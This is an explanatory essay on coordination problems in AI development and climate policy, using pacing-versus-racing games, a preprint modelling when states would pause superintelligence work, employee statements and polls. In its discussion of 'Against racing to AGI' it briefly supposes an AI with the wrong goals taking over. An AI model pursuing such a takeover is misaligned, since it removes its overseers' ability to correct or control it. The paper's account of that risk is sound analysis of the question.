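# Meta-coordination on AI and climate risk: why states and developers can fail to agree on restraint that each prefers

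## What does it mean to coordinate on how to coordinate?

Meta-coordination is, roughly, the problem of agreeing on how to reach an agreement. It arises when several independent actors would gain from holding back together but no higher authority can make them do so. Examples include governments whose economies run on fossil fuels and companies that compete to build more capable artificial intelligence. Before such actors can restrain themselves, they have to settle who takes part, what they are negotiating about and how they will decide. They can fail at any of these steps even though they all want restraint. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how, and an example with two companies is enough to show it.

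### Pacing and racing as a game

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Pacing means holding development to a rate that safety work can match, and racing means developing as fast as possible. Each company chooses without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second; higher is better.

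| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer that paces alone does worst, because it loses its position and still faces an unsafe race. The lone racer gets ahead but is also exposed to the danger it creates, so its payoff is 3, rather than the 4 it would get from joint pacing.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Two cells of the table qualify. If both developers pace, one that switches to racing drops from 4 to 3. If both race, one that switches to pacing drops from 2 to 0. So mutual racing holds itself in place just as firmly as mutual pacing does, although both companies would rather be in the other cell. (If the developers may also pick at random there is a third equilibrium, in which each paces with probability 2/3, but the slightest change in what either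 expects tips them out of it.)

Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each actor prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to, and to defect otherwise. The name comes from a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen. The game is also called a stag hunt, the name Skyrms (2001) uses in *The Stag Hunt*, after a passage in Rousseau where hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting the stag alone yields nothing. Skyrms also counts games in which hunting hares is worth slightly more when the other hunter isn't competing for them, as in the developers' table.

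Whether developer A should pace depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B pacing. A expects 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so pacing is better only if *p* is above 2/3. At even odds A should race, which makes mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium. Even if A isn't greedy and B isn't hostile, A should race if it is less than two-thirds sure that B will pace.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner of the race expects to keep its lead for good, a developer whose rival paces gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. A developer whose rival races still gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better either way, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium left. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each actor gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In *Evolution and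 the social contract*, Skyrms (2007) turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in the same way, by raising only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

The change from one game to the other is more gradual than their names imply. If the lone racer's payoff is *t*, a developer should pace only when *p* is above 2/(6 − *t*). That threshold is 2/3 when *t* is 3 and 4/5 when *t* is 3.5. When *t* is 4, even a developer certain that the other will pace is indifferent between pacing and racing. The developer therefore needs more trust to pace as *t* rises, and above 4 no amount is enough.

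Repetition has the opposite effect. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma in which players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Players either always defect or play a strategy he calls Trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then retaliates. Over the whole game, two Trigger players expect 7.5 each, while a constant defector who meets a Trigger player expects only 7. Against a constant defector, however, defecting yields 5 and Trigger yields 4. So there are again two equilibria, and the repeated dilemma has become a stag hunt. In the developers' dilemma, where a lone defector gets 5, the same calculation gives 10 for Trigger and 8 for defecting against a Trigger player, and 3 for Trigger and 5 for defecting against a constant defector. Repetition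 therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since each developer still has to guess which strategy the other is playing. The argument also fails if one developer can win so decisively that there is no next round.

Both games allow only one way to pace. Suppose instead that both companies want a joint limit, but A prefers rule X, a cap on computing power, and B prefers rule Y, a set of tests that every new model must pass. If they back different rules, no limit takes effect and the race goes on.

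| | B backs X | B backs Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs X** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A backs Y** | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |

Either rule is an equilibrium once both companies back it, and neither rule is better for both. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957 about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on whether states could agree to halt the most advanced AI, explains the game with two friends and two coffee shops.

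Trust doesn't help much here, because A can be certain that B sincerely wants a limit and still not know which rule to back. Suppose the companies choose without consulting each other. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other, each backs its own favourite with probability 2/3, so they back different rules five times in nine. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* adds that repeated play can also cause trouble, because a player may accept a worse result now to pull the others towards its preferred equilibrium later.

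### Agreements about agreements

A base-level agreement is an agreement on conduct, such as a cap on computing power or a limit on emissions or the speed of AI development. A meta-level agreement is an agreement on how the actors will reach a base-level agreement: who takes part, what they negotiate, how they make decisions and when the result binds. Meta-coordination is the problem of arriving at a meta-level agreement, or at matching expectations that serve the same purpose. Actors often solve this problem without any formal procedure. For example, two developers have solved it if both take it for granted that they will follow whatever limit their government sets.

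Research on training several AI agents together has encountered the same division. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) distinguishes two levels of coordination, selecting an equilibrium before play and selecting actions during play. A correlation device is a common source of signals that recommends an action to each player, as a traffic light does. It can coordinate actions during play, but the players still need a way to agree on how it chooses its recommendations. Similarly, a mediator or an international regulator can tell the parties what to do once they have accepted it, but the reasons they wanted one may also lead them to disagree about whether to accept it.

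"Meta-coordination" is not a settled term. The logicians Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) use it in passing in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, for players who must all pick the same one of several equally good protocols. Most researchers who study the problem never use the word. Game theorists write about equilibrium selection, political scientists about institutional design, agenda-setting and the formation of international regimes, and economists about constitutional choice, mechanism design and the formation of coalitions. These literatures address related but different problems. Work on equilibrium selection usually takes the game as given, whereas governments arguing over a voting rule disagree about which game to play next.

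### Where agreement can fail

Agreement can break down over at least five things: expectations, terms, procedure, uncertainty about the danger, and compliance. Real negotiations usually have several of these problems at once, but the remedies differ, so it helps to distinguish them.

In the first table, each actor would hold back if it were confident that the others would, so the obstacle is what each expects the others to do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that he opposes an outright pause in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In climate policy, the European Union offered before the 2009 Copenhagen summit to raise its target for cutting emissions by 2020 from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable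 efforts, but it never did so.

Actors who do trust one another may still want different terms. In the same November essay, Amodei asked for laws that would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up. Within hours, the leaders of his main rival, OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Many developing countries have wanted to divide emission cuts according to who caused past warming, while the United States has wanted commitments from every large emitter.

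Procedure determines who may settle a dispute and by what rule. A private pact among competitors to slow AI development could count as a cartel, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support. Members of the United Nations climate convention have never adopted a general voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined objectors can hold up the rest.

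The tables also assume that the actors know their own payoffs. In both cases they do not, because they do not know how large the danger is or where it begins. Roussel and colleagues cite data on more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from advanced AI. Climate scientists cannot say exactly how much warming would commit the Greenland ice sheet to irreversible melting.

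Compliance is the last problem to arise, and its importance depends on the game. In the assurance game, a developer that breaks a pacing agreement gets a payoff of 3 instead of 4, so the agreement needs little policing once each side trusts the other to keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by breaking the agreement, so someone has to monitor compliance. Roussel and colleagues concede that the lack of means to verify AI agreements could defeat even a halt that served each state's interest. In 2011, with its emissions well above its Kyoto Protocol target, Canada announced that it would withdraw from the treaty.

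### What "each actor prefers it" can mean

The claim that every actor prefers restraint can mean that each prefers joint restraint to a joint race, or that each prefers joint restraint to winning the race alone. The first preference holds in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that even in the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer the cooperative outcome. The second preference holds only in the assurance game, where the lone racer's payoff is 3 rather than 5. Showing that all parties would be better off under a treaty establishes only the first preference, which is not enough to show that the treaty would hold.

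Public statements tend to be vague on this point. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down. Taken at face value, this means they prefer joint pacing to a joint race, but it doesn't show whether either man would turn down a safe lead if the other offered him one. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states doesn't settle this either, because it concerns the cost of holding back while someone else races, which is the 0 in the table and is the same in both games. President Trump's reply to the proposal bears more directly on the second sense. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he meant it literally, he values the lone win above anything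 joint restraint could offer, though one slogan is weak evidence of how he ranks all four outcomes.

Climate differs from AI here because no country wins by emitting alone. Each is instead tempted to benefit from other countries' cuts while keeping its own cheap energy. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Conceptually's *coordination problems*, describes the same pattern for risks to humanity in general, where each nation would rather free-ride and the world therefore gets too little risk reduction. The second sense of "prefers" will often not hold for a small country, whose emissions barely affect its own weather. A very large emitter bears more of the damage it causes, so it has more reason to want the joint cut even if it must reduce its own emissions. In AI the temptation is to come first, and its strength depends on how long a lead would last and whether the leader could survive what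 it had built.

One developer that prefers winning to joint pacing is enough to prevent joint pacing. If the payoff for racing alone is 3 for A and 5 for B, B races whatever A does, so A does best to race as well, even though A prefers joint pacing to winning. A mistaken belief about B can have the same effect. If B's payoff is really 3 but A believes it is 5, A races, and once B expects that, it has good reason to race too.

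## Do AI developers and states really prefer joint restraint?

The preferences of AI companies and governments are hard to observe directly. The limited evidence comes from a statement by company employees, opinion polls, and attempts to work out what a self-interested state should want.

### A statement from inside the companies

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier (2026), a short statement to the US government. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It asks the government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

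The signatories ask for tools and don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Some press reports blurred this difference. For example, Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development.

A statement asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day it launched (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The statement's page later showed 1,171, and the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 a day after the launch (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, so the concern isn't limited to one company.

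The cautious wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also makes each one less informative. As thezvi points out, people could sign if they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, even if they thought the time for one hadn't come. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. So his signature doesn't even show that he prefers joint pacing to a joint race.

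Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to slow down, and commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His comment fits both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, because in both, an actor's worst outcome is to slow down alone.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who worries privately about the pace of AI may assume that people at rival companies don't. A public list of names lets the signatories see who else signed, and each knows that the others can see it too. That could matter a good deal if developers race mainly because of what they expect from each other. But the list makes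 only a quite weak fact common knowledge, that many insiders think coordination may become necessary. The signatories' comments are personal and don't establish whether their employers would hold back.

Two of the employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave friendly but vague replies. OpenAI said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Gold reported that Anthropic told CNN it was glad to see broad agreement, Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond.

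Even a firmer reply would have been weak evidence that a developer prefers joint restraint. In the assurance game, a developer always does better when its rival paces. Its payoff rises from 0 to 4 if it paces too, and from 2 to 3 if it races. So it has reason to speak well of pacing even if it plans to race.

### What voters say they want

Voters put pressure on the governments that could set the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted on 24–28 September. The pollsters asked whether AI technology in the United States is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Overall, 64% answered "too quickly", as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% answered "too slowly".

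Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in the same week, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 30% supported a temporary pause in the development of powerful AI to assess safety, another 47% wanted slower development for the same purpose, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% wanted a faster one. Support for slowing extends well beyond people who fear human extinction. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI and 65% saw a high risk of large job losses, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

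These questions don't mention a rival, so a respondent who wants slower development may be assuming that China would slow down too, or may not be thinking about China at all. Other pollsters have asked about the trade-off directly. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if that might cede the lead in AI to China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China.

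Voters who accept stricter rules while China takes the lead would not necessarily hold back AI development whatever China did, which is more than even the assurance game requires. Stricter rules are much milder than holding back development, and accepting the risk of losing the lead is different from accepting its loss. In an earlier survey by the same firm, from March 2025, a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. El Balad reports that Quinnipiac's respondents showed the same mixture of views, with 69% calling it important to compete with China and 81% putting safety ahead of leading the race.

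Support also depends on the options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64% of adults favoured an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. That is about twice the share that chose a pause in Quinnipiac's poll, which also offered a slowdown. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* shows a similar effect within a single survey, where support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking.

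An older poll by America's New Majority Project came closer to measuring the trust that the assurance game depends on. In that poll, 74% of Americans said they did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Someone with that doubt can sincerely want joint restraint and still want their own country to race. All these polls sampled Americans, so they provide no evidence about whether the Chinese public shares these wishes or doubts.

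### When a self-interested state would pause

Roussel and colleagues approach the matter from the other end, and calculate what a self-interested state should prefer. Their preprint, which has not gone through peer review, concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Four quantities determine which is better:

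- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead that one state, the frontrunner, has over the other, the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. It falls on both states, whichever of them caused it.
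- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overturn a lead.

If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner's odds of winning are *e* to the power Δ/σ. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds by *e* to the power 0.15/σ. With σ at 0.1 and no gap between the states, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. But a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk.

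Depending on these quantities, the states are in one of four regions, which the preprint calls worlds. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's head start more than it fears a catastrophe. Trust is the assurance game, in which joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria, so the states pause only if each believes the other will. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it would probably win anyway and does not want to gamble, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

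The preprint's formulas give the minimum *C* at which a state will pause. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both states do the same thing, and let *B* = 0.15/σ. A state will keep to a joint pause if *C* is at least (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*⁻ᴮ)*q* − 1. It will pause even if its rival races if *C* is at least (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*ᴮ − 1)*q* − 1. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, these conditions give the following ranges of *C*.

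| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both do the same | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | below 1.6 | none | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | none | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | none | above 3.6 |

Expectations matter most between evenly matched states, because they have the widest Trust region. Suppose two states both think that losing control would be five times as bad as a safe win is good. If they are level, they may pause or race depending on what each expects the other to do. If one has a 73% chance of winning, it will pause whatever the other does, and the laggard will then pause too. At lower values of *C*, a larger lead creates a different problem, because the frontrunner's restraint gives the laggard a chance to overtake it.

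For evenly matched states, lowering the prize *W* from 1 to 0.7 means a joint pause becomes stable at a *C* of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers this threshold by the same amount. It also means that each state will pause whatever the other does once *C* reaches about 2.2, instead of 8.9. A higher σ makes luck matter more, so racing adds less to a state's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but this fits their formulas poorly, because one of the two states always wins in them.

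The 15% risk is a judgement. In a footnote, Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5% and that an older survey put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. They also cite the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier. They settle on 15% as a reasonable figure given all this, without deriving it from any of them. The choice makes a difference. For evenly matched states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, a joint pause becomes stable at a *C* of about 2.9 if the risk is 5%, and about 0.5 if it is 31%. (The same number also fixes how much speed a state gains by racing, so changing it changes both.)

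The model assumes that states prefer joint restraint to a joint race, the weaker of the two preferences distinguished earlier. A joint race gives each state 0.85 times its payoff from a joint pause, minus 0.15*C*. Since *C* is a cost, each state prefers the joint pause in all four regions, including the one where both race. The model derives when a state would also prefer joint restraint to racing against a rival that has paused.

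Even this applies only to a pause that delays development for safety work. In the formulas, two states that pause still end up with a safe winner and a safe loser, in the same proportions as before. A laggard or a frontrunner might feel differently about a lasting ban, under which nobody wins.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of *C* are rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories that called for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. These show that governments took an interest, but not that any government put the cost high enough to leave Preemption. Roussel and colleagues don't estimate *C* for the United States or China, and they treat each state as a single actor with one decision to make. They expect that adding more states would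 shrink the regions in which pausing is rational.

### Whether winning is worth as much as it seems

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mainly disputes the value of winning the race. (Leonard Dung also co-wrote the preprint on pausing, so the two works are not fully independent.) AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI agents at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. People who favour racing usually think that AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, joint restraint gives 3 each, a joint race gives 2 each and a state that holds back alone gets 0.

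They dispute the payoffs for racing on two grounds. First, racing increases several risks that the winner also faces. An AI with the wrong goals might take over, a small group might use an obedient AI to seize power, or a rival might start a war to avoid losing the race. Rapid disruption could also cause societies to break down, or people could gradually hand over control to AI systems. These risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others. Second, they question whether the first state to build AGI would completely dominate the rest.

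If they are right, the payoff from racing alone could fall below 3, turning the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but that would not be enough to stop the race. If racing alone were worth 2.5, to take an illustrative figure, a state should hold back only if it were at least 80% sure that its rival would too. If the added dangers also reduced the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1, it would need to be only two-thirds sure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think that deterrence and offers of cooperation can change what the opponent does.

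They also set out reasons why someone might not want joint restraint. AGI that does what its users intend could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and delay would postpone those benefits. Research on making AI safe may depend on having more capable systems to study, in which case slowing everyone down also slows the safety work. An actor that finds these arguments convincing and considers the danger small could prefer a joint race to joint restraint. Neither of the two-company games allows for such an actor, and trust would not change its preference.

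### Is coordination the difficulty?

Some people who follow AI closely doubt, for opposite reasons, that coordination explains the lack of restraint. Katja Grace (2026), whose survey of AI researchers is cited above, doubts in *An easy coordination problem?* that coordination should be hard for the people involved. She names Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies and say that AI endangers humanity. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if the four of them talked and decided they wanted one. She thinks they could surely win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the deal. She thinks the leader of China is reachable too, since he has interests like anyone else.

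Her post is a series of questions, and in the crucial one she assumes that the four already want to pause together. The post does weaken the common excuse that rivals can't communicate, since these men can telephone each other, unlike the players in a one-shot game. But even if they talked, they might prefer different limits, and a private pact would still face the legal problems mentioned earlier.

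Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments lack the incentive to agree on a treaty. The United States, he says, has little to gain from one because it can regulate its own companies if it wants to. Verification would mean giving outsiders access to closely guarded models and facilities, which neither Washington nor Beijing wants to do. Smaller countries have no leverage over either. Governments also disagree about how much AI matters and keep changing their minds as it advances, so terms they all like this year may no longer suit any of them by the time a treaty is ready. On this account, there is no agreement that all sides prefer and that better diplomacy could secure.

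Leicht accepts that incentives can sometimes align. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted an arms race once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He expects agreements on AI to be narrow and to follow some crisis. In the terms of the model above, he thinks that the great powers are in Preemption and that only an event that makes racing look worse to them will move them out. He therefore disagrees with Roussel and colleagues mostly about how much governments' perceptions have already changed. They regard the summits and safety institutes of 2023 to 2025 as progress, while he thinks the summits fell short and notes how close the US government came to closing its institute.

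Grace and Leicht could both be right, because they are talking about different actors. Company heads might manage a pause among themselves if their governments let them, while the governments do not want one. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

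Events could favour one view over another. If the heads of the main companies negotiated seriously and quickly settled on a joint limit, that would support Grace. If they agreed on terms and a government then blocked the deal, that would favour Leicht's account. If they all wanted a limit but couldn't agree on which one, or on who should enforce it, the problem would be coordination. The absence of any serious attempt to negotiate is harder to interpret, since it could mean that they don't want a pause or that each assumes the others would refuse. An agreement between states that came only after a disaster wouldn't favour Leicht over Roussel and colleagues, or the reverse, because both accounts predict it.

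Conditional commitments, which bind an actor only if named others also act, would reveal more about what states and developers prefer than further statements of concern. If a state or company refused to pause on terms it had itself proposed, even though its rivals had accepted them and everyone could check compliance, it probably wouldn't prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Accepting would show that it does, but not that it prefers joint restraint to winning, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also accept if the promise was binding. Showing that stronger preference would require the actor to hold back while it was ahead and nobody could punish it for racing.

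## How can actors who want the same outcome miss it?

Suppose every developer prefers joint pacing even to winning the race alone, and they all know this about each other. They then face the payoffs in the opening table, where a developer gets 4 if both pace, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it paces alone. They can still end up racing, because knowing what developer B wants doesn't tell developer A what B will do. If B expected A to race, B would race too, to get 2 instead of 0, and B's preference for joint pacing doesn't rule out that expectation. Economists call this doubt about what others will do "strategic uncertainty".

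A loses 2 if it paces while B races, but only 1 if it races while B paces. So A needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will pace before it paces too, and mutual racing is risk-dominant. Mutual pacing is payoff-dominant, meaning it is the better equilibrium for both.

Game theorists have disagreed about whether payoff dominance or risk dominance should be used to predict what people do. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. Charness (1998) recounts in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* that Harsanyi later dropped payoff dominance and relied on risk dominance alone.

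At even odds, pacing becomes the better choice if the payoff from joint pacing rises from 4 to more than 5, or if the payoff from pacing alone rises from 0 to more than 1. Protecting a developer that ends up pacing alone can therefore help as much as increasing the payoff from joint pacing.

### When everyone has to hold back

Now suppose there are six developers. A developer that paces gets 4 if the other five also pace and 0 if any of them races. A developer that races gets 3 if the other five pace and 2 otherwise. Pacing is therefore better only if a developer is more than two-thirds sure that all five others will pace. If it thinks they decide independently, each of them must be about 92% likely to pace, because 0.92 to the fifth power is about two-thirds. If each is only 90% likely to pace, the chance that all five do is 59%, and racing is better. With twenty developers, each of the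 others would have to be about 98% likely to pace.

Whether the developers choose independently matters a lot. If all five would follow the same law, and would race without it, a developer needs to be only two-thirds sure that the law will pass.

In the six-player game, a developer that holds back gets no benefit if even one other refuses to. This fits AI only if a single racer could endanger everyone or take the whole market. It fits climate less well, because emissions cuts still bring some benefit when one country refuses to make them.

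### How private doubt can remove an equilibrium

So far the developers have known their payoffs exactly. In a global game, each player instead receives a slightly inaccurate private signal of the payoffs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proves that in games with two players and two actions, this slight doubt can leave only the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the proof with two people deciding whether to invest, and the same reasoning works for the two developers.

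Suppose that racing lowers a developer's payoff by *x*. A lone racer then gets 3 − *x* and two racers get 2 − *x* each, while the payoffs for pacing stay the same. In the opening table, *x* is 0. Pacing is better if the rival paces with a probability above (2 − *x*)/3. A developer should therefore pace whatever its rival does if *x* is above 2, and race whatever its rival does if *x* is below −1, which means racing brings an extra benefit. Between those values, joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria if the developers know *x* exactly.

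Now suppose each developer estimates *x* from private tests, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3. Before testing, neither had reason to expect one value of *x* more than another. Neither sees the other's estimate, so each thinks its rival's is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own.

A developer with an estimate below −1 races. A developer with an estimate of −0.9 thinks there is about a 41% chance that its rival's estimate is below −1, and so at most a 59% chance that the rival will pace. It would need that chance to be 97% to pace itself, so it races too. The same argument applies to every estimate up to about −0.56.

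Both developers can work this out, so each expects a rival with an estimate below −0.56 to race. Pacing is then too risky for a developer whose own estimate is below about −0.26. Two more rounds of the same reasoning raise the cutoff to −0.06 and then to 0.09, which is above the opening table's value of 0.

The boundary stops rising at 0.5. A developer exactly on the boundary thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race, and at 0.5 those odds are just enough to justify pacing. Similar reasoning works downwards from 2. Developers with estimates above 2 certainly pace, which makes pacing safe for those with slightly lower estimates, and so on down to 0.5. The only strategy left is to pace if the estimate is above 0.5 and race if it is below.

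A developer that estimates *x* at 0 therefore races, even though it puts the chance that *x* is below −1 at less than one in a thousand. More accurate tests would not restore joint pacing, because they shorten each step of the argument but the steps still end at 0.5.

With six developers who must all pace, the boundary is much higher, so racing has to look more dangerous before any of them holds back. A developer whose estimate is at the boundary has no idea how it ranks among the six, so it sees only a one-in-six chance that the other five estimates are all higher. A developer should therefore pace only if *x* is above 1.5.

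The argument depends on the doubt being private. Morris and Shin argue that models have several equilibria partly because they treat the payoffs as common knowledge, which lets the players coordinate their beliefs perfectly. A public report can therefore change behaviour more than a private one of the same quality, because each reader also knows that the others have read it. Climate negotiators are better placed than AI developers in this respect, because governments read the same assessments from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, whereas an AI company learns about many dangers from tests of models that nobody outside the company has seen.

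The result also weakens as the game gets more complicated. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner showed in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single outcome still survives with any number of players and actions, provided that each player has more reason to choose a higher action when others do. But which outcome survives can depend on fine details of the errors.

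The evidence on whether people behave this way is mixed. Harrison, in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, describes the experimental support as strong. But *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* found that private doubt about payoffs influenced subjects less than doubt about the number of players, and that behaviour under doubt about payoffs was further from the theoretical prediction. Morris and Shin do not claim that anyone reasons through all the steps. In the many-player games they study, a player reaches the same decision by treating every possible share of cooperators as equally likely, which is roughly what someone with no idea what the others will do might assume.

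### Why confirmations don't produce common knowledge

If private doubt is the trouble, even a long exchange of messages between the developers may not be enough to resolve it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows this with two players who must coordinate, though only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. Even if many statements of the form "A knows that B knows that A knows" are true, the players can behave quite differently from players who have common knowledge.

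A version with the developers' payoffs shows why. At least half the time there is no danger, and each developer does best by racing, whatever the other does. Otherwise their payoffs are those in the opening table, and at first only A knows this. The developers' computers then exchange messages automatically. A's computer notifies B's, B's confirms the message, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. On average 99 messages get through, and each developer sees only how many its own computer has sent.

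If A learns of no danger, it races. If B hears nothing, there is probably no danger, so B races too. Suppose A has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either A's message was lost or B's confirmation was. A's message is slightly more likely to have been lost (50.3%), because B's confirmation could be lost only if A's message had arrived. If A's message was lost, B has heard nothing and races. So B is at most 49.7% likely to pace, well short of the two-thirds A needs in order to pace, and A races.

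B faces much the same problem if it has confirmed A's message and heard nothing more. Either B's confirmation or A's reply to it was lost, and the confirmation is more likely to be the one that was lost. In that case A has had no reply and races, so B races too. The same reasoning applies after ten messages or a hundred. Both companies know about the danger, and each knows that the other knows, but they still race because the sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived.

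This conclusion requires racing to be risk-dominant. If a developer needed to be only 40% sure that its rival would pace, the 49.7% would be enough and both could still pace. The conclusion also requires an open-ended chain of confirmations. If A sent a single message and B's computer never replied, A could be 99% sure that it had arrived, and both could safely plan to pace whenever A sent one. Automatic confirmations make things worse because a missing reply makes the sender less sure that its message arrived.

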